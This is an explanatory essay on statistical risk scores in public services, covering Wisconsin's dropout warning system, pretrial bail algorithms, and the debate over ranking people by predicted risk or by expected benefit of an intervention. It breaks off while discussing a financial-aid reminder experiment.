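# Using AI to Support Rather Than Replace Human Decisions in High-Stakes Public Services: The Argument for Interventions over Predictions

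## How a risk score becomes a decision in a public service

Courts, child-protection agencies, job centers, schools and hospitals use statistical tools to predict what will happen to the people they deal with. A court may use one to estimate the chance that a defendant will miss trial, and a school may use one to estimate the chance that a student will drop out. The output is usually a risk score, a numerical estimate, computed from past records, of how likely a person is to have a given outcome. In most of these services, an official still makes the final decision.

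Developers and agencies have mostly judged risk-scoring tools by how well they forecast. The argument for interventions over predictions is that agencies should instead design and judge a tool by whether the people who use it take better actions, with better results. The argument takes its name from a 2018 paper by Barabas and colleagues on risk assessment in criminal justice. An intervention here is any action toward a person, including an investigation, a service, a medical treatment or detention.

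### From records to outcome

In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI), which oversees the state's public schools, launched a Dropout Early Warning System. A hypothetical student in that system is about to enter ninth grade. Last year she missed 22 days of school, changed schools once and did badly on the state math exam.

Those facts are her records, or X in the notation of *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Wisconsin DPI's guide for school staff, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, lists attendance, suspensions, moves between schools, test results and demographic attributes among the inputs. A model turns the records into a score, R, between 0 and 100. A score of 70 means that about 70% of similar students in earlier years graduated on time, so a low score signals a high risk.

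The department then sorted the scores into categories, written Ŷ, using a cutoff of 78.5 and a margin of error of about three points for most students. Our student's score of 70 is below the cutoff even with the margin added, so she gets the label "high risk". A classmate with a 77 would get "moderate", because the cutoff falls within his margin of error.

The next step is the decision, D. A school counselor looks at the list and arranges tutoring for the student, calls her parents, or does nothing. The outcome, Y, is whether she has graduated on time four years later. These steps take place under a policy, Z, which is the department's choice to introduce the tool, show its results to certain staff and give them certain advice about it. The same steps occur in a court that decides whom to jail before trial, and in a hospital that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

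| Link in the chain | Pretrial court | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Records (X) | Background and criminal record | Patient history |
| Score (R) | Chance of failure to appear | Chance of sepsis |
| Category (Ŷ) | Low, medium or high risk | Alert to a nurse, or no alert |
| Decision (D) | Release, supervise or detain | Early attention, or routine care |
| Outcome (Y) | Defendant appears, or misses the court date | Patient develops sepsis, or does not |
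| Policy (Z) | Rule on whether judges see the score and how they must respond | Guidance on how staff respond to an alert |

A risk score (R) can change the outcome (Y) only if it leads someone to act differently. As Raji and colleagues put it, telling a decision-maker that the risk of some future incident is 80% cannot by itself improve the outcome.

If a teacher expects less of a student after seeing a list of high-risk students, that is also a response to the risk score, and it could push the outcome the wrong way. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, objected that listing children this way labels them before they have had a chance. Her worry is not evidence that the label did harm.

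### What accuracy measures

Predictive accuracy is how well forecasts match what later happens. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) distinguish two parts of it in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Discrimination is whether people who have the event get higher risk estimates than people who do not. Calibration is whether estimated risks match observed rates, so that, for example, the event happens to about 30% of the people with an estimated risk of 30%.

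The most common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). Here, it is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen student who dropped out a higher risk than a randomly chosen student who graduated. A coin flip would achieve 0.5, and a model that ranked every such pair correctly would achieve 1. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) calculated an AUC of 0.80 for the Wisconsin score, using about 215,000 eighth-graders whose graduation outcomes they could check. This means the score ranked four out of five such pairs correctly, not that it was right about 80% of students.

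The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when the scores are far from the true risks. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change the AUC, but surgeons who followed the new estimates would withhold advanced surgery from women who almost certainly have cancer. For this and other reasons, Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUC value is high enough to make a model "useful".

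Wisconsin's score had a milder version of the problem. It consistently understated students' chances of graduating, although it ranked them in roughly the right order. Perdomo and colleagues consider this mostly harmless in a tool used to rank students, except that the score understated White students' chances by more. Among students who graduated at a rate of 80%, White students had scores of around 35 and non-White students had scores closer to 60. A counselor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach White students before non-White students with the same risk.

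Choosing a cutoff requires a judgment that no accuracy measure can supply. Doctors often use a 10% threshold for the ovarian model, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Wisconsin's department chose a cutoff of 78.5 early in the program to put a suitable number of students in each category. That is a sensible way to keep the list manageable, but it does not weigh the harm of missing a student who needs help against the drawbacks of helping one who would have been fine.

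### Baseline risk, potential outcomes and treatment effects

The categories did separate students by graduation rate. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. Most "high-risk" students therefore still graduated. Some may have done so because a counselor stepped in, while others would have graduated anyway. Nobody can tell from the records which were which, because they don't show how the students who got help would have done without it.

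Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes, which are what would happen to the same person under each possible decision. Y(1) is our student's outcome if she gets a mentor, and Y(0) is her outcome if she does not. Each outcome is recorded as 1 if she drops out and 0 if she graduates. Her baseline risk is her chance of dropping out without a mentor. It is written E[Y(0) | X], which means the average of Y(0) among people with the same records, X.

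The treatment effect is the difference the intervention makes, Y(1) − Y(0). For one student, it is −1 if mentoring prevents a dropout, +1 if mentoring causes one (say, by pulling her out of classes she needed), and 0 if it makes no difference. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean over everybody. Researchers can also take the mean among people who share the same records, which gives the conditional average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. In practice, this is the closest anyone can get to an individual's effect, because calculating that would require two outcomes and only one ever occurs.

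Mentoring has an effect of 0 on two kinds of student: those who would graduate even without a mentor, and those who would drop out even with one. Students in the second group have the same outcome without mentoring, Y(0), as students who would graduate only if mentored. Even a perfect forecast of who will drop out without a mentor would therefore put the students mentoring can help and those it can't together at the top of the list, without distinguishing between them.

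Many deployed scores mix baseline risk with the effects of past decisions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers usually train models on all past cases together, whatever officials did in each. Suppose schools had always given intensive help to chronically absent students, and it worked. The data would make absence look safer than it is without that help, and the forecast would no longer hold if a district stopped providing it. In some services, the decision makes the outcome impossible to observe, a problem known as selective labels. For example, the data can't show whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released.

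### How much the tool leaves to the official

An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the case. For example, a district would be automating its decision if it enrolled every student with a score below 60 in summer school without an employee opening a file.

A tool may issue a recommendation that the official can override, sometimes only by doing extra work. Raji and colleagues cite a US state law, HB 463, that requires judges to follow a risk tool's recommendation or record their reason for not doing so. The extra paperwork is small, but it makes agreeing with the tool easier than overriding it.

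Wisconsin gave schools the risk score only as information. The department called it a "starting point for inquiry", urged schools to combine it with more current local knowledge, and let them set their own cutoffs. It advised schools to look at high-risk students first but did not require them to.

A tool can also propose or prepare an action, for instance by summarizing a student's file or drafting a letter to her parents for the counselor to correct, send or discard. Wisconsin DPI took a small step in this direction when it told schools that they could respond to a high-risk score and low attendance with a program aimed at attendance. This guidance added a possible cause to the forecast, but schools still had to find the program and run it.

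Everything except the automated decision counts as decision support on paper, but a counselor with several hundred students who works down the list and never opens a file has in effect handed over the choice of whom to see. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) of the US government's personnel office tells agencies to ask whether the justification for a hiring decision actually comes from the official's own judgment or from the AI output, and warns that formal human approval does not settle the question.

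### What makes a service high-stakes

A judge can jail a person whom the law presumes innocent, a child-protection agency can separate a child from its parents, a benefits office can cut off a household's income, and a hospital can treat a patient too late. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues, more than 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use risk assessments.

Scarcity makes these decisions even more consequential, because helping one person often means not helping another. Many US cities have rationed housing for homeless people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which scores a person's vulnerability after an hour-long conversation full of sensitive questions. People subject to such decisions can seldom go elsewhere. A defendant cannot choose another court the way a shopper who dislikes a website's suggestions can try another shop. Liu, Raji and colleagues say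 people in this position can only respond, appeal or contest.

Dropout scores matter because counselors' time is scarce and a diploma affects a student's life for decades, even though nobody's liberty is at stake. In a bail court, defendants whom the tool wrongly flags have the most to lose from its errors, whereas in Wisconsin it was the students whom the tool missed, assuming that flagged students got any help.

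### How an accurate score can leave outcomes unchanged

It is uncertain whether labeling students "high risk" helped them graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff between "moderate" and "high risk", so they were much alike apart from the label. The "high risk" label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. The label may have helped a lot or not at all, and the estimate covers only students near the cutoff. Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction paused the system in October 2023, telling districts that it would explore data tools that met schools' current needs.

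An accurate score achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. About two-thirds of Wisconsin's districts logged on to the system regularly, so in the others many labels probably went unread. Non-use cannot explain the weak result above, because the comparison excluded districts that never logged on. But logging on does not by itself help a student, and Perdomo and colleagues conjecture that schools lacked the guidance and resources to act on what they saw.

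A risk score can also fail to help because someone acts on it and the action does not work. There is little evidence on this link, and *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) describes causal studies of what follows a risk prediction in higher education as "rare". One of the clearest is *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak and colleagues, 2022), a randomized experiment at a large Dutch university in which student counselors received individual risk information. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but dropout did not fall and grades did not rise. This could mean that counselors changed little in what they did or that counseling was the wrong remedy. The study suggests that counselors might need more actionable feedback and recommended practices.

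*Keeping an Eye on Students* (Berens, Henao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a warning email sent to students at a German university who had a high estimated risk of dropping out. The average effect was not statistically significant, but the effect differed by prior activity. Students who had been active before the email, particularly those outside science and engineering, signed up for fewer exams and got modestly better grades. Inactive students, whom one would most want to reach, did not respond.

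The remaining way to fail is to give help to the wrong people. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this problem using the example of a college that wants more first-year students to return. Some students lack the math they need and would benefit from tutoring. Others work too many hours and need money.

In a simple numerical version of their model, four of 16 students lack the math and four are overworked, with one student in both groups, and anyone with either problem leaves. A perfect forecast flags all seven who will leave, but tutoring them all keeps only the three whose sole problem is math. A math test is a worse forecast because it misses the three students who are only overworked. But tutoring the four students it flags also keeps the three whose sole problem is math, at little more than half the cost.

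The model assumes that the college knows exactly what causes students to leave and what each remedy does, which is much more than real schools know. Even with that knowledge, Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that, within their model, predicting the outcome is never the most useful measurement for choosing an action unless a single action is decisive. For our ninth-grader, the counselor would need to find out why she missed those 22 days.

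## The case for interventions over predictions, and the case for prediction

In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argued that courts and probation services should use risk assessment for diagnosis, as a counselor does by asking why a student missed school before choosing how to help her. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica had reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts use, was biased against Black defendants. Researchers were still arguing about which statistical definition of fairness such a tool should meet. Barabas and colleagues thought these researchers had overlooked the more basic question of what the tools were for.

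### Four generations of risk assessment

US criminal justice agencies have assessed risk in some form since the 1920s. At first, trained professionals evaluated offenders on a standard list of topics to find a treatment that might reform them. Nobody tested their judgments statistically. By the 1970s critics considered these assessments subjective and inaccurate, and a belief that "nothing works" to reform offenders was displacing rehabilitation.

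Developers of second-generation risk assessment tools used regression, which finds how much weight to give each fact in order to best predict an outcome. They preferred facts that looked objective and predicted well, such as age and criminal history. An offender cannot change either, so a high score gave officials a reason to keep someone locked up but did not show them how to make release safer.

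In the 1980s, critics began asking for tools that would help lower the risk of reoffending. The third generation of tools added "criminogenic needs", meaning changeable circumstances that may affect reoffending, such as unemployment and drug abuse. Many of these were weaker predictors than criminal history, but officials could do something about them. By the 1990s, a fourth generation also covered traits that might affect how someone responds to treatment, such as self-esteem and psychological disorders.

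Most of the tools in use by 2018 were therefore intended partly for treatment. Barabas and colleagues object that developers still chose the "needs" by regression, a method adopted for pure prediction. They also worry that excitement about machine learning, and about pretrial tools in particular, will pull the field back toward forecasting. They consider even a bail hearing an intervention, citing evidence that high bail, which often leads to detention, increases reoffending in the long run. In their view, a judge therefore has to ask whom to release and under what conditions.

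Barabas and colleagues also connect predictive tools with mass incarceration, and this is the weakest part of their case. Standardized prediction and prison numbers rose together from the 1970s, but legislatures were also rewriting sentencing rules in those years. The history shows a correlation, and the paper warns courts against relying on correlations.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

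One argument against choosing treatments by regression is that a single model for everybody can miss what matters to a subgroup. Criminologists have found that childhood sexual abuse, addiction and lack of work often lead women into crime. Yet critics of the LSI-R assessment found that its risk factors mostly reflected research on men.

Regression also relies on differences between people, so it can miss causes of crime that they share. If nearly everyone the police arrest in a city grew up poor, poverty does little to help predict which of them the police will arrest again, however much crime it causes. Barabas and colleagues take this point from Seth Prins and Adam Reich, who argue that some designers of risk tools confuse the causes of crime with the causes of individual differences in crime.

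Finally, a fact can predict an outcome without causing it. In another example from Prins and Reich, intensive policing leads to more re-arrests and makes people resent the police. Resentment then predicts re-arrest, and a tool may list it as a treatable need called "antisocial cognition". But treating the resentment will not reduce re-arrests, because the intensive policing that causes them continues.

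An invented example shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose 100 people leave prison for a heavily policed neighborhood and 100 for a lightly policed one. In the heavily policed neighborhood, 80 resent the police, and officers re-arrest half of those who do and half of those who don't. In the lightly policed neighborhood, 20 resent the police, and officers re-arrest a tenth of each group. Across both neighborhoods, officers re-arrest 42 of the 100 people who resent the police and only 18 of the 100 who don't.

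A therapy that ended the resentment of all 100 resentful people would leave the number of re-arrests at 60, while policing both neighborhoods lightly would cut it to 20. An analyst without data on policing would wrongly conclude that resentment more than doubles the risk of re-arrest. The example assumes that resentment itself has no effect on re-arrest, which may be false in a real city. It also measures arrests rather than crime, which lighter policing could increase or reduce.

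Barabas and colleagues would still use machine learning, but to generate hypotheses. An algorithm would search the records for features that strongly predict reoffending. Researchers would then ask which of these might be causes, what treatment could change them and when in a sentence to offer it. They would test the treatment by assigning it at random. In the policing example, such a trial would find that therapy left re-arrests unchanged, and researchers would have to look for a common cause of the resentment and the arrests.

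When a trial is impossible or unethical, researchers can compare similar people who happened to receive different treatment. A Florida study did this for electronic monitoring and found that it reduced new crimes, with the smallest reduction among violent offenders.

Barabas and colleagues admit that criminal justice has rarely worked this way. In one large survey of US evaluations, only 16% of interventions had gone through a randomized experiment. Correctional facilities lack resources, lawyers have been slow to accept trials, and some researchers object to leaving vulnerable people in an untreated comparison group. Barabas and colleagues answer that medicine faced the same difficulties and overcame them. That is a reasonable case for feasibility, but they are proposing a research program and don't offer a working tool that has given a court better results.

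### When a forecast is enough

Three years earlier, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) had made nearly the opposite complaint in *Prediction Policy Problems*. They thought economists focused so much on causes that they neglected decisions for which a forecast is enough. In their example, one policymaker faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella, so he only needs to know how likely rain is.

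They put the distinction into a formula. Let D be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of changing the decision is then

dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂D)

The term ∂π/∂D is what the decision is worth when the outcome stays the same. An umbrella is worth a lot in the rain and nothing in sunshine, so evaluating this term requires a forecast of Y. ∂Y/∂D is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂D is zero and only the forecast matters. For a rain dance, only the causal effect matters, because the dance has no value apart from any rain it brings and ∂π/∂D is therefore zero.

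Their real example is hip and knee replacement, which about 500,000 people a year receive under Medicare, the US insurance program that mainly covers older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterward. The team used insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients. This would have avoided 10,512 futile operations and redirected $158 million a year. It would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, or nearly four for every futile operation avoided.

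Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object in *Against Predictive Optimization* that this treats all patients with the same risk of death as if they would benefit equally. Some recover faster than others, and some might gladly accept a high risk of dying within the year for a chance of walking without pain. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They checked signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, and found that these did not vary significantly with predicted mortality. But this check covers only average need and cannot show what a particular patient would choose.

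The surgery example is a forecasting problem only because doctors already knew from other evidence what a joint replacement does for a patient who survives. Raji and colleagues generalize this, arguing that prediction is enough when decision-makers already know how their decision will change the outcome, and they accept that this is true in many cases.

By that test, the uses that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues list for public policy are mixed. A forecast of how long someone will be unemployed can help that person decide how much to save, much as a rain forecast helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. But predicting which young people are at highest risk, in order to choose whom to enroll in a program, is useful only if the program works for them, and the forecast contains no information about that.

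### Bail decisions in New York

The most detailed case for prediction is about bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies New York City, where state law required judges in bail hearings to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. A defendant in jail cannot flee, so nobody needs a causal study of whether detention prevents failure to appear. Judges instead need to predict what each defendant would do if released.

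The team used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

This does not prove that the judges made mistakes, because they might have recognized the danger and still thought jail too harsh. To find out, the team compared lenient judges with stricter ones, who saw similar defendants because case assignment depended largely on who was working that day. If judges ranked defendants by risk and differed only in how much risk they would accept, the additional defendants stricter judges jailed would be the riskiest of those lenient judges released.

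The second most lenient fifth of judges could have filled all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. Averaged over all the stricter judges, jailing defendants in order of predicted risk would have prevented as many failures to appear as the judges did, with less than half as many extra detentions. This result is fairly secure because the calculation only considers jailing people who were in fact released, and what they did while free was recorded.

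The better-known figures come from a bolder simulation, in which the algorithm ranks everyone and so also releases people whom judges had jailed. It produced about 25% fewer failures to appear at the same jailing rate, or the same rate of failures with about 42% fewer people in jail. ("Crime" in the abstract means failure to appear in the New York data.) The team could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The estimated gains are too high if judges had good reasons for jailing them that the records omit, although the results were similar under fairly extreme assumptions about such reasons.

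The simulation also assumes that judges follow every recommendation. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues expected courts to use the algorithm as an aid, perhaps like a car's lane-departure warning, and said that only a pilot could establish its real effect. But one of their findings counts against trusting judges to improve on a score. They trained another model to imitate the judges, then simulated releasing defendants in the order it ranked them. This model did much better than the judges, which suggests that the other factors influencing judges in the courtroom were mostly noise.

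Later research by the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that a substantial portion of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct before trial, according to The Jerusalem Post. But the research gives less support for replacing judges with an algorithm. Courthouse News quotes him as writing that doing so has "ambiguous effects" that depend on the policymaker's goals.

A forecast is enough in the bail study because the judge has two options and the law specifies one outcome. If either an option or an outcome is added, the judge also needs to know what effect each option would have. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced failures to appear, but a risk score cannot identify who would respond to a reminder. The score also does not measure how detention affects a person's later offending or employment. Much of the dispute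 between Barabas and Kleinberg is therefore about whether a tool's designer should take the court's current options as given.

### From courts to other services

Barabas and colleagues wrote only about criminal justice. In a 2025 paper, Liu, Raji and colleagues extended the argument to health care, education, employment, housing and finance. The paper grew out of a five-day workshop for computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and social scientists. They argue that introducing a risk score in any field is a policy change, because it changes how staff make decisions, and that the institution should design and evaluate that change as a whole.

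The housing questionnaire VI-SPDAT shows why the extension is plausible. Cities use its vulnerability score to decide who gets housing support, but a person's vulnerability is not the same as how much they would benefit from more intensive support. Courts have a similar problem when they use failure-to-appear scores to assign supervised release, which can include electronic monitoring or help from a counselor. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues, the evidence on whether supervised release works is mixed, so a court cannot assume its effect as it can with jail.

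They also note that an agency without a predictive model still has to ration its services, usually through priority categories and staff discretion, a comparison that critics of prediction often leave out. These categories can contain unstated and conflicting goals, such as favoring local residents and favoring the sick, and a flawed score may improve on them. But a score may also make a shortage look like a technical matter, and Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that predictive systems can lend legitimacy to austerity.

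Barabas and colleagues wanted to stop using machine learning for prediction in criminal justice altogether. In 2026, Raji and colleagues made a broader but milder argument. They ask organizations to compare ranking by risk with ranking by benefit and to choose between them openly. They accept that an agency may want to protect the people who are worst off, even if its help would achieve more elsewhere. They also ask for separate evidence on whether a score changes decisions and on whether those decisions change outcomes. New York City, for example, publishes extensive material on the validity of its release assessment but not on how judges' decisions vary with the score.

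### Three claims that need separate arguments

This literature often combines three claims: tools should target causes or benefits, developers should build them around a human's decision, and agencies should judge them by outcomes. Someone can accept any one and reject the other two.

A city might automatically text court reminders to the defendants whose attendance is likely to improve most as a result. This targets the reminders by expected benefit, but no official makes a decision about any defendant. If the city also relies on estimates from an old trial elsewhere and never checks its own attendance figures, it is not judging the tool by outcomes.

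A defense lawyer might insist that a judge decide every case because defendants are entitled to argue with the person who can jail them. The lawyer would hold this view even if an algorithm got better results, and might not object to the judge seeing an ordinary risk score.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues judge their algorithm by missed court dates and the number of people in jail, although it only makes predictions. Anyone who cares only about outcomes should also be willing to remove the human from a decision when the human makes outcomes worse. Raji and colleagues accept that decisions should be fully automated when the model and the person have the same information and errors have serious consequences.

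The three claims are separate, so evidence for one may not bear on the others. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which gave judges a risk score in some cases and withheld it in others, can show whether that score helped, but not whether a tool that estimated benefits would have helped more. Judging tools by outcomes is the least controversial claim, since the leading advocates of prediction accept it. Targeting by estimated benefit is harder to defend as a general rule because of what an agency has to know to do it.

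### What it takes to estimate an effect

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without help, so estimating a treatment effect requires assumptions, which Liu, Raji and colleagues set out. One is that every kind of person in the data could have received either decision. If a school mentors every student with more than 30 absences, its records contain no comparable student without a mentor. Another is that helping one person does not affect someone else's outcome, which is doubtful when two families compete for one apartment.

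The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If judges released defendants who seemed remorseful, and these defendants were also more likely to return to court, an analyst without data on remorse would wrongly attribute their return to being released. A randomized trial removes this problem, but trials are expensive and their results may not apply in another city. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the causal approach gives up much of what makes predictive tools attractive, including the promise that an agency can buy one ready to use. An agency might wait years to learn whether its decisions had worked.

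Ordinary risk scores avoid less of this difficulty than they seem to, because past decisions affect them too. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that gave hospital patients with asthma a lower risk of readmission because doctors tended to send them to intensive care. Estimating these patients' baseline risk requires working out what would have happened without intensive care, which is a causal question. Raji and colleagues still consider baseline risk easier to estimate than a treatment effect. They are right, because baseline risk requires estimating an unobserved outcome only for treated patients, while a treatment effect requires doing so for untreated patients as well.

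A small agency with no trial and few records may do better with a sound forecast of risk than with a poor estimate of who would benefit. It should at least ask whether the people at highest risk are likely to respond to what it offers.

Even a perfect estimate of each person's benefit can draw attention away from causes that no individual treatment can address. Barabas and colleagues make this criticism of existing risk tools, but it also applies to much of their own proposal. In the policing example, a trial that randomly assigned therapy to individuals would show that therapy does not reduce re-arrest, but not that policing is responsible, because everyone in a neighborhood is policed the same way whether or not they get therapy. Researchers would have to compare neighborhoods to learn that, and a judge could not prescribe a change in policing anyway. Barabas and colleagues suggest adding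 ethnography and other qualitative research, which might at least have identified policing as a possible cause.

Raji and colleagues respond that deciding whom to help is only one way to improve outcomes, since an agency can also redesign the service, enlarge it or offer it to everyone. They cite recent work in which expanding access did more for welfare than improving predictions. Some critics also argue that better targeting delays deeper reform. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) sympathizes with that worry and calls fixes for biased algorithms "a bandage for a bandage", but he concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements prevent larger ones.

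### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Narayanan and colleagues take a stronger position. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. In a 2023 draft, they call the practice "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that a developer must justify each use before anyone else has to show that it does harm. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and examined eight consequential ones in detail. These include COMPAS and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate.

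They look for seven flaws in each tool, starting with the gap between prediction and intervention. Several others concern accuracy:

- Developers often predict a stand-in for what they care about. The Allegheny tool predicts placement in foster care, because nobody has a complete record of maltreatment.
- The training data may not match the place where an agency uses the tool. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a common pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so its thresholds lead to too much detention.
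- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all. A model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137.

The remaining flaws concern the tools' effects on the people they score. When two groups have different rates of an outcome, no calibrated score can also give them equal false positive rates, so developers cannot remove every disparity by adjusting the algorithm. Proper explanations and appeals would take much of the staff time that the tools are meant to save. People may also change their behavior in response to the score. A proposal to allocate donor kidneys by predicted years of life gained failed partly because it would have given patients less reason to protect their own kidneys.

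This criticism still applies to tools that leave the decision to a person. Judges who see COMPAS scores and call screeners who see Allegheny scores can disagree with them. Wang and colleagues say their case weakens when an official treats a score as one factor among several. How much it weakens depends on the flaw. A screener can ask whether a family's high score reflects poverty or abuse, which the model cannot distinguish. But when a glitch gave some Allegheny families the wrong scores, the families did not know and could not object, and the screeners got no explanation of the scores from the tool.

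Defenders of prediction can reply that human judgment and simple rules share many of its flaws. A judge cannot observe undetected crime either, and rarely learns whether a decision was right. Wang and colleagues discuss a version of this reply from Johnson and Zhang, who criticize the category rules that agencies use instead of predictions. Officials seldom state the goals of such rules or test whether they work, and organized interest groups can lobby for a category of their own. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules, and that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand often predict about as well as machine learning.

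Wang and colleagues also defend categories on democratic grounds. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people. People could understand these rules, argue about them, and work out roughly when their turn would come. For college places or research grants, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, though they doubt that one would suit bail.

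The economic case favors prediction. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education by comparing each policy's benefits with its net cost to the government. The return was infinite in every case, meaning that the policy more than paid for itself. They called for more research and careful evaluation, not immediate expansion. A burden of proof on developers would require something similar.

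The evidence from Wang and colleagues better supports requiring proponents to justify each use of predictive optimization than rejecting all of it. They chose their eight tools for their importance and documentation, not as a representative sample, and they have only partial or circumstantial evidence for many of the flaws. They also allow that a tool may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm, so the comparison with existing practice is decisive. In the 2024 version's abstract, they drop the phrase "presumptively illegitimate" and say that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". They wrote in the 2023 draft that they had found no problem for which prediction was enough, but Wang and Kapoor later joined Raji and colleagues in accepting that it often is.

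One objection to detention based on risk would remain even if a tool met every test of performance and improved outcomes. Narayanan describes such detention as a form of "precrime", because the state jails people for what they might do. He presents this as a debate worth having and does not take a side. The same objection applies to a judge who predicts danger without a score.

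## Ranking people by risk or by expected benefit

Suppose a city has housing support for 100 households and 300 households have applied. Risk ranking gives the places to those most likely to become homeless without help. Benefit ranking gives them to those whose risk the help would reduce most. Raji and colleagues write the two rules as cutoffs:

- Risk ranking: help if E[Y(0) | X] > t
- Benefit ranking: help if E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > t

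As before, Y(0) is the outcome without help, Y(1) is the outcome with help, and X is the information recorded about the person. The cutoff t depends on the number of places available and differs from rule to rule.

The first formula is for a bad outcome, such as homelessness, where a high value means a high risk. The second is for a good outcome, such as graduating on time, where a high value means that help makes the outcome more likely. If Y = 1 stands for homelessness, help that works makes Y(1) − Y(0) negative, so a city that used the second formula would pick the households that the help harmed most. When Y is a harm, the benefit is the drop in risk, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X].

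A household's benefit from help cannot exceed its baseline risk, because risk cannot fall below zero. For example, help can lower a 10% chance of becoming homeless by at most ten percentage points. Ranking households by risk is therefore a reasonable first guess at who would benefit most, but the available help may do little for a household at high risk.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the 300 households fall into three groups of 100. The high-risk households have serious problems that the support does little to solve, and those in the middle group are mostly behind on the rent.

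| Group of 100 households | Risk without help | Risk with help | Cases prevented by helping all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Middle risk | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Low risk | 10% | 8% | 2 |

Without help, 110 of the 300 households would become homeless. If the city ranks by risk, all 100 places go to the high-risk group and prevent five cases. If it ranks by benefit, they go to the middle group and prevent 20. A lottery would give each group about 33 places and prevent nine cases on average. Ranking by risk therefore prevents fewer cases than a lottery, even though the city knows each group's risk exactly.

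With 200 places, both rules reach the high-risk and middle groups and prevent 25 cases, although risk ranking starts with the high-risk group and benefit ranking starts with the middle group. The choice of rule matters most when places are scarce. It also affects how much adding places helps. The second hundred places prevent 20 cases in a city that ranks by risk, but only five in a city that ranks by benefit.

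Suppose instead that help cuts every household's risk by a quarter. The risks fall from 60% to 45%, from 40% to 30% and from 10% to 7.5%, so the benefits are 15, 10 and 2.5 percentage points. Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit now put the households in the same order, so the city can use a risk score without estimating who would gain most. Anyone who defends ranking by risk as the efficient choice is assuming that benefit rises with risk.

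Forecasting still has value. Suppose that, in the original example, the city could tell exactly which 110 households would become homeless without help. If it gave its 100 places to households drawn at random from those 110, it would prevent between 24 and 25 cases, assuming that help never causes homelessness. That is better than ranking the groups by benefit, because no place would go to a household that would have stayed housed without help. Forecasts of social outcomes are far less accurate than this, but a more accurate forecast can improve targeting by ruling out people who do not need help.

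### How risk and benefit line up in practice

Benefit rises with risk for some kinds of help but not for others. Some of the best evidence comes from the City University of New York, which worked with the behavioral-science organization ideas42 to send students texts and emails reminding them to renew their federal financial aid. In 2017, they assigned half of 25,167 community-college students to get the reminders. By a non-binding priority deadline, 43% of students assigned to get reminders had filed, compared with 37% of the others.

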